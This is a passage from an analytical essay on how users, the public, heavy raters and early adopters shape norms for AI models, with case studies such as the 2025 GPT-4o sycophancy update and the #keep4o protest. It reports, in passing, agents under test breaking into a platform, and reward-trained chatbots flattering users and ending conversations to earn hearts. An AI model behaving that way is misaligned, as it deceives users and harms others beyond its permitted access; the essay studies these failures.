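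Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy. More than half of the answers were firm limits, a visible record of what the agent was doing, or the ability to undo its actions. Programmers and the public may be applying much the same principle to different actions. Most of the non-programmers in Yan's study wanted an agent to ask before spending money, and a payment is harder to reverse than an edit to a file. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible.

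To find out, a researcher would have to ask both groups about the same specific action. Before the simulated day, for example, Yan asked participants separate questions about paying a necessary fee of under $40 to finish a task the user had requested, buying an optional extra nobody had requested, deleting obvious junk, and permanently deleting an old record. If programmers and the public differed on the fee but agreed about deleting the record, a developer could give people a choice about small payments and still set a firm default for deletions.

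### Whether events have changed people's minds

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If news like this makes the public warier of agents, that is a circumstance effect. Measuring it requires answers to the same question from before and after the news.

One possible baseline is a deliberative forum, in which a sample of the public learns about a subject, discusses it and then gives its views. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum in November 2025 where 503 people in India and the US considered how agents should be used. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the forum with Meta and other companies, planned a broader one for 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a related project, around November 2025, that asked people around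 the world how far they trusted agents and which trade-offs they would accept.

If the later forum repeats some of the questions, a change in the answers people give before discussion would be reasonable evidence that opinion has moved. Answers given after discussion are less suitable, because most of the public hasn't spent hours thinking about agents. They may still help with a longer forecast, since later users will probably know more than today's public.

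Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026, shortly after the break-in. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. The most likely explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents, not that incidents make people careless. Still, the survey provides no evidence that this knowledge had made developers more careful.

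Improvements in the technology can also change users' behaviour. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff's success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The better agent and the staff's four extra months of practice may both have contributed.

Changes in who uses the product can hide such trends. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which suggests better models weren't the only cause. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic thinks the newcomers may be part of the reason, along with people returning from holiday projects to ordinary work. The decline is therefore poor evidence that anyone had lost trust in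 the agent.

Separate polls are also hard to compare. In an earlier UK survey that Enock and Margetts cite, 63 percent of people considered language models beneficial and 47 percent were concerned about them. In their own survey, 77 percent were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70 percent were worried about the risks. Hope and worry may both have risen, but the two surveys differed in wording and recruitment. At least 47 percent of Enock and Margetts's respondents must have been both enthusiastic and worried, so enthusiasm does not imply support for looser rules.

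### People who are not the user

Users' approval is least informative when a rule protects somebody else. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine an innocent or a malicious motive for each request to a chatbot and judge its reply. For example, a person might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or to rework them to offend particular groups. People liked full answers best whichever motive they were given, and the motive made almost no difference to how ethically appropriate they found the reply.

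Participants were role-playing, but users who actually want offensive jokes are unlikely to like refusals any better. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would teach it to help with the jokes, because the people the jokes were about had no say in the ratings.

When the chatbot withheld something, participants preferred a vague reply that seemed cooperative. It produced less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. But this kind of reply hides that the model is declining to help, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for truthfulness in the PRISM statements. As with flattery, people may reward behaviour that breaks a rule they endorse.

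AI experts may not speak well for everyone, because their outlook on AI is very different from the public's. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences.

| View | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
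| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own life | 57 | 55 |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56 | 58 |

Experts were 39 points more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, but the two groups gave almost the same answers about control and regulation. A difference in optimism is therefore a bad way to estimate a difference in norms. However, these questions were about government regulation and personal control, so experts and the public could still disagree about when a model should refuse a request.

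Gender probably accounts for some of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and men are a majority in the field. Men were also more positive than women in Enock and Margetts's UK survey.

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026, excluding infrequent ones, and found that those who delegated most to it were the most optimistic about their future pay and job security. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Their optimism concerns their own careers, so it doesn't show which rules they would accept for people whose work AI may replace.

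Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, shows how much users and bystanders can disagree about a technology. Google began selling it to volunteers in 2013 for $1,500. Many of them were enthusiastic, but people around them couldn't easily tell whether the camera was on, and some bars and cinemas banned the device. In 2014, Google advised wearers to ask permission before filming others, and in January 2015 it stopped selling Glass to the public.

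Bystanders' objections were one of Glass's problems, along with its high price and short battery life. Feedback from wearers could not have shown whether a stranger in a bar would mind being filmed. Sales figures for newer camera glasses can't show this either, because they count only the people who chose to wear them. A forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) held with Meta in November 2025 asked the more useful question of who should decide whether people may use AI glasses in different places.

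A little arithmetic shows how much a survey of users leaves open. If a share s of the population uses AI, then

support in the population = s·U + (1 − s)·N

where U is support among users and N is support among non-users. Suppose that 58 percent of people use AI, as in the Ipsos survey, and that 60 percent of them support a rule. Support in the whole population could be anywhere from 35 percent, if every non-user opposes the rule, to 77 percent, if every non-user supports it. Interviewing another 10,000 users would not narrow that range. Weighting the users by age and gender narrows it only by assuming that non-users think like users of the same age and gender, and their decision not to use AI is a reason to doubt that.

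Even if everyone eventually used AI, people's preferences would still depend on whether an AI was acting for them or for someone else. A tenant may want their own agent to bargain hard over the rent, but want the landlord's agent to be candid about what the landlord would accept. The tenant would favour different rules depending on whether a survey asked them as the user or as the other party. More experience with AI won't remove this conflict, because it comes from the person's position.

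The table lists the clearest known difference for each type of norm. Only the PRISM statements measured norms of model behaviour directly.

| Type of norm | Size of the known difference | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | People with graduate degrees about 11 points more likely to request it; no clear link with familiarity | Fairly weak: exploratory analysis of statements from 2023 |
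| Guardrails | People "very familiar" with AI about 23 points less favourable | Weak: few people and a wide margin of error |
| Manner and general quality | Ranks differ by 2.8 places out of 28 across age groups | Good for what people like, weak for norms |
| Acting without asking | Full automatic approval in about 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% at 750 sessions | Good for programmers' habits, weak for what the public would accept |
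| Protecting other people | Experts and the public 2 points apart on regulation, despite a 39-point gap in optimism | Good for views on regulation, very weak for model behaviour |

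## How heavy users come to dominate the feedback used in training

When groups of people want different things from AI, a model's behaviour depends partly on whose feedback reaches the developer. Even if the developer invites everyone to give feedback on equal terms, most of it can come from heavy users, because they have more chances to rate the product.

### Counting ratings instead of people

Suppose a company uses ratings to find out whether people like an agent that acts without asking. Divide the users into groups. In each group, n is the number of people, r is the average number of ratings each person gives, and s is the share of those ratings that are favourable. If the company pools all the ratings, it gets

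pooled support = sum of (n × r × s) / sum of (n × r)

If it gave each person equal weight, it would get

support per person = sum of (n × s) / sum of n

The table shows an invented example.

| Group | People | Ratings each | Total ratings | Favourable ratings | Favourable (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 10 | 20 | 200 | 140 | 70 |
| Light users | 90 | 1 | 90 | 36 | 40 |
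| Everyone | 100 | 2.9 | 290 | 176 | 61 |

Support is 61 percent when all ratings are pooled, but only 43 percent when each person counts equally (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40). Heavy users are a tenth of the people but give 69 percent of the ratings, which makes a minority view look like a majority one. Pooled support would still be just over 50 percent if each heavy user gave only five times as many ratings as a light user.

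With two groups, the error is the difference between heavy users' share of ratings and their share of users, multiplied by the gap in support between the groups. Here that is (0.69 − 0.10) × 30, or about 18 points. Uneven rating causes no error if the groups agree, but if they disagree, collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions does not reduce the error.

People who never rate have an r of zero, so the pooled figure leaves them out. Suppose half of the light users in the example never rate, and only 30 percent of those non-raters like the agent. The other half give two ratings each, and 50 percent of them like it. Support among all 100 people is still 43 percent, but pooled support rises to 64 percent. Giving each rater a single vote would lower it only to 54 percent, because that limits the influence of frequent raters but still leaves out the people who never rate.

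Heavy use doesn't guarantee influence. The number of ratings a person gives depends on both how much they use the product and how often they rate it, so a programmer who sends 200 requests a day but never rates a response has no influence through ratings. Other kinds of feedback have an equivalent of the rating rate. On social media, it is the number of posts a person writes. In a test before release, it is zero for everyone the company didn't invite. Researchers who offer free access in return for conversations can get a similar imbalance. The people in WildChat, for example, resembled Bing Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones.

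### How few people rate

Only a few companies have published figures on how many chatbot users give ratings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to US adults in August 2022. Over about three months, 31 percent of users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once.

Ratings were much rarer on a coding assistant that Google built for its own staff. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 of the assistant's users for nine weeks and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 users gave any, and at least two thirds gave none.

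Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, lets people put a heart on a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand gets one. By contrast, the Alexa chatbot described in *Sounding Board* (2018) asked people at the end of each conversation how they felt about speaking with it again, and they gave a score in 43 percent of conversations that lasted at least three turns.

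| Product | Kind of rating | Users who rated (%) | Conversations rated (%) | Messages rated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sounding Board | Score from 1 to 5, on request | Not given | 43 | Not given |
| BlenderBot 3 | Optional thumbs | 31 | 19 | About 4 |
| Google's coding assistant | Optional thumbs | At most 32 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Meta AI | Optional heart | Not given | Not given | 0.1 |

Asking people directly probably explains much of Sounding Board's higher rate, although the products and their users also differed. These figures don't show how the ratings divide between heavy and light users, so the 20 to 1 ratio in the example above is only an illustration.

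Analysts can also remove light users before looking at any feedback. Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests, a threshold based on the median, to leave out newcomers who were just trying the tool. This is reasonable for a study of how developers work, but it excludes roughly half of the tool's users.

To include users who don't click thumbs up or down, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in users' next messages. This gave a signal in about 8 percent of turns, 13 times as many as the thumbs ratings did. Most of the signals were negative, and conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. If a developer pooled these signals, someone who argued with the assistant for an hour would count for more than someone who got an answer and left. Users who were more negative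 in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to return in the next four, and those who didn't return gave no feedback in that period.

### Training a model on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on such rare reactions, using a million of Meta AI's replies chosen so that 10 percent had a heart instead of the usual 0.1 percent. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so a working spreadsheet formula that someone used without leaving a heart counted the same as an answer someone disliked.

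People tended to give hearts in emotional conversations and for recommendations and help with personal writing, and they often used them to end a conversation warmly. They rarely gave one to a refusal, even when the model was right to refuse. The researchers tried to filter out examples that would teach the model to be less safe, but this made little difference, so they relied on a separate reward for safety.

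They then trained versions of a chatbot with different amounts of weight on hearts and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the most weight received 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and started ending conversations for no reason. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, presumably because replies with that word had been twice as likely to get a heart.

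The 28 percent increase meant that about 128 messages in every 100,000 got a heart instead of 100, which is too few to show broad approval. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Everyone got the same new personality, including people who wanted a spreadsheet formula.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This may only be because people who enjoy chatbots both give hearts and come back, so it doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts will retain users who never give them.

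### Heavy users in short experiments

Before releasing a change, companies often run an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and compare them with users who have the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other, but not to the whole user base, because only people who open the product during the test take part.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50 percent chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, of whom two thirds are heavy users. In general, someone who visits with probability p each day will take part in a test of k days with probability

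1 − (1 − p)^k

Almost all of this website's light users would appear in a one-week test. But someone who visits about once every 30 days has only a 21 percent chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 38 percent chance in a two-week test. If a product has many such users, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

Having too many heavy users early in a test can change a company's decision. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a nine-day test on the Chinese messaging app WeChat with 333,870 participants. The new version ranked search results so that content the user had already read or watched in the previous week came first. For four days it appeared to increase clicks, but from the fifth day the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Heavy users had more reading history for the new version to use,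 and they made up a larger share of the sample at the start. The researchers think this partly explains the early result. They doubt that people's reactions changed with practice, because users would hardly have noticed the difference.

The same researchers examined 600 WeChat tests that had run for more than three weeks on average, and treated each test's final result as correct. If WeChat had stopped each test as soon as the sample was large enough by the usual calculation, it would have detected 36 percent of the changes that worked and wrongly approved 11 percent of those that didn't. Waiting until the sample resembled the user base would have raised the first figure to 49 percent and lowered the second to 8 percent. In more than 70 percent of the tests, however, the sample was already representative at the usual stopping point, so heavy-user bias was a problem in only a minority.

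### When the novelty wears off

Early results can also mislead because the same people react differently once they get used to a change. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, call this a novelty effect and give the example of notifications, which people respond to at first and later learn to ignore or switch off. At LinkedIn, where they worked, the effect was most common with notifications, big changes that people wanted to explore, and recommendations drawn from a small pool.

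Heavy-user bias is a composition effect, and the novelty effect is an experience effect. Either can make a promising result fade over the first week, so a downward trend isn't enough to tell which one is responsible. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the change to one random group, waiting until its reaction settles, and then giving it to a second group. On any later day, the difference between the groups shows how much of the reaction comes from novelty. An AI company could test a new chatbot personality this way.

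Short tests are not usually misleading. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought novelty effects were common but seldom turned a good result into a bad one. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. At Pinterest, an experiment with notification badges raised daily use by 7 percent at first and still raised it by 2.5 percent in the long run.

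The specialists named content quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook switched off some of its protections against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent. Watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken the comparison group's.

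Sigerson and colleagues note that there is little systematic evidence on such reversals, largely because long experiments are expensive. The outcomes also measured activity, so they show what kept people coming back, not what rules they endorsed. Flattery from a chatbot may be more like clickbait than like a notification badge, because it is pleasant immediately and its harms take longer to notice. If so, short tests are most likely to go wrong on this kind of change.

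### April 2025: the update that users liked

The best-known failure of user feedback in AI began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes to training. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

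Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, though none of them tested for sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released the update.

The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

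The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then took good ratings as a sign that the training had worked. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would pass that test.

The testers' doubts were a better forecast than the users' ratings, but they were vague. The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. They were also experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec well. The spec discourages sycophancy, so they were judging the model partly against a norm, while the users were saying whether they liked its answers.

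This is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they thought every new version felt slightly off, their warning would have been weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI also doesn't say how many users disliked the update. Most people may have been content with it while a minority complained. In that case, the testers predicted what OpenAI and its critics would decide, but not what the typical user felt.

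Heavy users may not have caused the mistake either. OpenAI doesn't describe the people in its A/B tests, and a more balanced group might have made the same mistake, since participants in PRISM-X also rated sycophantic models higher.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would let testers' concerns block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an extra "alpha" phase for people who want to give direct feedback before a launch. These volunteers may explain problems that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can't, but they will probably be more enthusiastic than most users. The company will still get no feedback at that stage from people who don't volunteer.

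### August 2025: the protest against losing GPT-4o

Less than four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. In early August it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many objected, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company changed course within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it restored the model for paying subscribers.

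*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on X between 6 and 14 August by 381 accounts. More than half of these accounts posted once, while one posted 79 times, and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of all the posts. Judging the protest by the number of posts would give those ten accounts about 11 times the weight they would have if every account counted equally.

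About 27 percent of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. Some people had named the model and mourned it as a friend. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others found GPT-5 colder or less creative.

Some protesters argued from principle. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The share was 52 percent among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. Lai suggests that losing the choice turned private grievances into a collective demand, though the data show only that the two kinds of language appeared together.

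These arguments are closer to a norm than a preference for GPT-4o's warmth is. Someone who enjoys GPT-5 can still think a company should give notice before withdrawing a model people rely on. This norm is more about the company's conduct than the model's, but it could apply to everyone.

Many of the protesters were probably heavy users, given how much they said they relied on the model, but Lai's data cover how often people posted, not how often they used ChatGPT. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts are evidence of why some people objected, but not of how many users agreed with them.

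OpenAI restored GPT-4o too quickly to have found out what most users wanted. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the decision to "a subset of Plus and Pro users", paying subscribers who had asked for more time to move their work to a new model and said they preferred GPT-4o's style. The company says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm. This shows how much influence the protesters had, but not that they had foreseen what other users would want. Establishing that would require data on how many other users chose the warmer settings.

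### February 2026: what 0.1 percent means

Bringing GPT-4o back let paying users show what they preferred. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day and that the company would retire it on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another user revolt, partly over the new model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also retired GPT-5.1 in March but kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API.

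The obvious conclusion is that the protesters of August had spoken for almost nobody. But the 0.1 percent understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because most users had no way to choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. Free users who preferred GPT-4o therefore counted as people who hadn't chosen it. The share among those who had access is

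share among people with access = share of all users / proportion with access

If we assume for illustration that 5 percent of users had access, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose.

The figure was also lower because GPT-4o was not the default and subscribers had to select it. Some who liked it may have stopped bothering, or decided not to depend on a model that OpenAI had already removed once. Others may have left ChatGPT in August. A daily count also misses someone who used GPT-4o only for a weekly writing session. By January, OpenAI had given its newer models some of the warmth people had missed, so some users could have switched because the protest had succeeded.

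Even so, the figure is evidence that the wish to keep GPT-4o was not widespread. Paying users who strongly preferred it only had to select it from a menu. If 2 percent of those with access did so on a given day, the other 98 percent preferred something else, didn't care enough to switch or weren't using ChatGPT that day. The posts from August would have been a very poor guide to how many people would keep choosing the model.

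OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 0.1 percent of its users would be 500,000 people. As the usage figure suggested, most users lost nothing they were using when GPT-4o disappeared, but judging by the protests in August, some were very upset. A company deciding whether to keep a model needs both kinds of evidence, because someone who likes a model's jokes and someone who has built a business around it each add one to a count of users.

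Some of the protesters may also have had a need that others will come to share. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. If that continues, more people will have something to lose when a company withdraws a model, and they may want a warning, time to adjust or a way to carry their history over to another model. The protesters met this problem early and cared a lot about solving it, which fits von Hippel's description of a lead user. They may have anticipated how others will want companies to retire models, even if they were wrong about which model others would choose. A developer could test this by asking ordinary users about a rule on notice periods without mentioning GPT-4o.

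## How early users shape what later users want

OpenAI says the people who protested about losing GPT-4o helped shape the warmth settings of its next models. If later users like those settings, the protesters will seem to have predicted that preference, although they helped produce it.

Early users can also influence norms this way. Suppose a developer stops its shopping agent from asking about small purchases because early users found the questions tedious. Newcomers may get used to this and approve of it a year later, which would make it seem that the early users' preferences had predicted theirs.

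When newcomers want the same rule that early users wanted, the early users may have foreseen that preference or caused it by influencing the default. They foresaw it if newcomers would have come to want the rule even under a different default. If newcomers would instead have approved of whichever default they met, the early users influenced what they wanted. A developer with one product and one default can't tell which happened, because it never sees how newcomers respond to a different default.

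### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower may not repay a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower less able to repay. They measure the quality of such a prediction by its performative risk:

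PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the predictive model's settings, which determine its forecasts, and Z is a person's characteristics and outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of Z after someone acts on the forecasts. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the forecast is for one person, and E averages this loss. In ordinary prediction, D does not depend on the forecasts.

In an invented example, the more support a developer forecasts for unasked small purchases, the more of its agents it allows to make them, and the more people get used to the idea:

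later support = 20 + 0.6 × forecast

The developer forecasts 70 percent support for the rule based on early users, but later support is 62 percent. The developer updates its forecast to 62, support falls to about 57, and after several more rounds both figures settle at 50. The forecast is now exactly right and will stay so however often the developer repeats the survey. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, and they prove that repeated updating will reach one if, among other conditions, outcomes don't react too strongly to forecasts. But if every agent had kept asking, only 20 percent of people would have supported the rule.

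Stronger influence can make opposite forecasts come true. If 70 percent of people approve of whichever rule their first agent followed, a developer can predict either that most people want to be asked or that most don't, and be right as long as its agents follow the predicted rule. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of foresight. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 paper on such forecasts, shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from what happens.

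A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may have a reason to steer people. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70 percent, plus 0.2 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 75 percent then matches the actual chance exactly. A forecast of 83 percent is too high, because the coin lands heads only 77 percent of the time. But its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Similarly, a developer could make its users easier to predict by pushing them all towards one opinion, whether or not that opinion was good for them.

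### Eight versions of the same chart

The ideal way to find out how much early choices influence later ones would be to run history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

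Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The worlds had the same songs and, because assignment was random, much the same kinds of people.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than they were among people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid.

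Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible. Comparing the worlds showed how much of the apparent agreement about music in each one came from the choices of its first few hundred listeners. An observer who saw only one world could easily have thought that its hits were bound to succeed.

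A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false information on 12,207 people by inverting the song popularity chart. Most songs became as popular or unpopular as the false chart showed, although the very best songs recovered in the long run. So influence has limits, and people would probably not come to accept a default that most of them find awful.

These experiments are the clearest evidence here that early choices can cause later ones, because random assignment rules out the other explanations. But they measured free downloads, and people risked nothing by downloading a song. A high download count could also have led more people to try a song without making anyone like it more. The difference between trying and liking matters for defaults too, because users of an agent that never asks can't find out whether they would like being asked. The researchers think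 influence is stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than in their experiments.

### How "RT" spread on Twitter

Twitter had no retweet button in its early years, so users invented their own ways to repeat someone else's message and credit the source. *The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks* (Kooti, Yang and colleagues, 2012) traced seven of these ways through 1.7 billion public tweets.

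| Marker | First use | People who used it by September 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| via | March 2007 | 751,547 |
| HT | October 2007 | 8,346 |
| Retweet | November 2007 | 36,601 |
| Retweeting | January 2008 | 50,400 |
| RT | January 2008 | 1,836,852 |
| R/T | June 2008 | 5,300 |
| Recycling symbol | September 2008 | 3,305 |

The first thousand users of each marker had about a hundred times as many followers as ordinary users. Their profiles often contained words such as "geek", "developer" and "entrepreneur", while other people's mentioned love, life and music. Yet the two markers that prevailed, "RT" and "via", spread well beyond this group to less active people with fewer followers.

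Most people seem to have learned a marker from someone else. Of the first 100 users of "RT", 65 percent followed someone who had already used it, as did 86 percent of the first 1,000. No single person was crucial, since people usually saw a marker from several others before they adopted it. *Modeling Adoption and Usage of Competing Products* (2014) also found that social influence and people's own recent use explained the popular markers better than spontaneous adoption did.

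This is weaker evidence of influence than the music experiment. Once a marker is common, almost everyone follows somebody who uses it, so exposure would rise even if exposure had no effect. People also tend to follow others like themselves, who might have chosen the same marker anyway. Kooti and colleagues had data on who followed whom only as of September 2009, so some people may have adopted the marker before they started following an earlier user.

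An early start or a founder's support wasn't enough for a convention to win. "Via" appeared ten months before "RT". The recycling symbol, which was hard to type, came last even though one of Twitter's founders promoted it and another supported it. Tweets could have only 140 characters, and the first message with "RT" used all of them, so the brevity of "RT" was an advantage. Mason, in *The Emergence of Conventions in Twitter*, a talk about the same research, adds that "RT" was specific to Twitter and that timing mattered. Early users supplied the options, but later users had the same character limit and might well have preferred "RT" without early users' influence.

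Kooti and colleagues distinguish a convention from a norm. Someone who ignores a convention seems odd, while someone who breaks a norm has done something wrong. A convention can become a norm when people begin to rebuke those who ignore it. For example, users may at first see a request for confirmation as just what agents do, and only later feel wronged by an agent that skips it.

### Newcomers who ignored the intended use

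Early users and companies can also fail to set a lasting norm. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* describes how companies first sold the telephone as a business tool. Doctors and drugstores used it for orders, and businessmen told their wives to keep the line free. In 1909 a telephone manager found that 30 percent of calls were "idle gossip", averaging seven and a half minutes each. If the other calls averaged three minutes, gossip took up just over half of all calling time.

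Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, a study of American telephone advertising, argues that the industry had expected people to use the telephone like the telegraph, and that consumers made it sociable despite the industry's resistance. One manager disapproved of conversation on the telephone, but companies came to see that they could make money from it. By 1911 a Californian firm was advertising the telephone as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives.

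A forecast based on the telephone's first business customers would have missed one of its main uses, social conversation. New kinds of users, including women at home and farming families, brought new wants, which is a composition effect. Early users had only a weak influence on what later users wanted, partly because nothing in the telephone prevented people from chatting. The makers of an AI model have more control because they can train it to refuse uses they dislike. Newcomers may then never discover that they would have valued those uses.

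Norms of politeness changed as well. In 1901 the etiquette writer Annie Randall White thought it inexcusable to invite anyone but a close friend to dinner by telephone. By the 1920s Emily Post, the best-known American authority on manners, accepted such invitations because other people already did, explaining that custom had removed the disgrace.

The telephone's history can't show how common friendly calls would have become without the companies' encouragement. Companies first discouraged these calls but later advertised them, so they were partly responsible for the habit's later growth. The telephone industry is also only one case, and historians are more likely to write about a company that misjudged its customers than one that judged them correctly.

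### The protest against News Feed

Facebook's early users objected strongly to a default that later users accepted. In September 2006 the company introduced News Feed, which automatically showed people what their friends had just done on the site, such as joining a group or ending a relationship. Before that, they had to visit a friend's page to see such changes (Schneier, 2006, *Lessons From the Facebook Riots*). The feed followed people's existing privacy settings, according to Fortune (2016), so users mostly objected to how conspicuous it made their activities.

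A student started a group to protest Facebook's News Feed, and Time reported that it had more than 745,000 members about 72 hours later. Ruchi Sanghvi, who worked on the feature, recalled in a 2016 Fortune article that about 10 percent of users threatened to leave or boycott Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, apologised, and Facebook added privacy controls. But The Harvard Crimson noted that the feed remained, and similar feeds later became a standard part of social media.

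Facebook gave the protesters new controls, and the organisers said these met most of their basic complaints, according to International Business Times. The protesters may have stopped because Facebook now respected their view of privacy better, not because that view had changed. Their protest therefore doesn't show that people dislike any change and soon get over it.

Other protesters may never have cared much, since joining the group took one click. Some may have left the site. Most of Facebook's eventual users joined later and never used it without a feed. To find out whether anyone changed their mind, a researcher would have needed to ask the same people about the original feed, without the new controls, in 2006 and again a few years later.

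The protest also shows how a forecast can prompt changes that keep it from coming true. Suppose early users warn that people won't accept an agent that reads their messages, and the developer responds by letting users exclude private conversations. If later users accept the agent, the warning will look wrong even though it was right about the original design. A developer who compares old complaints with later satisfaction should therefore record what it changed in between.

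### Habits formed in the first few conversations

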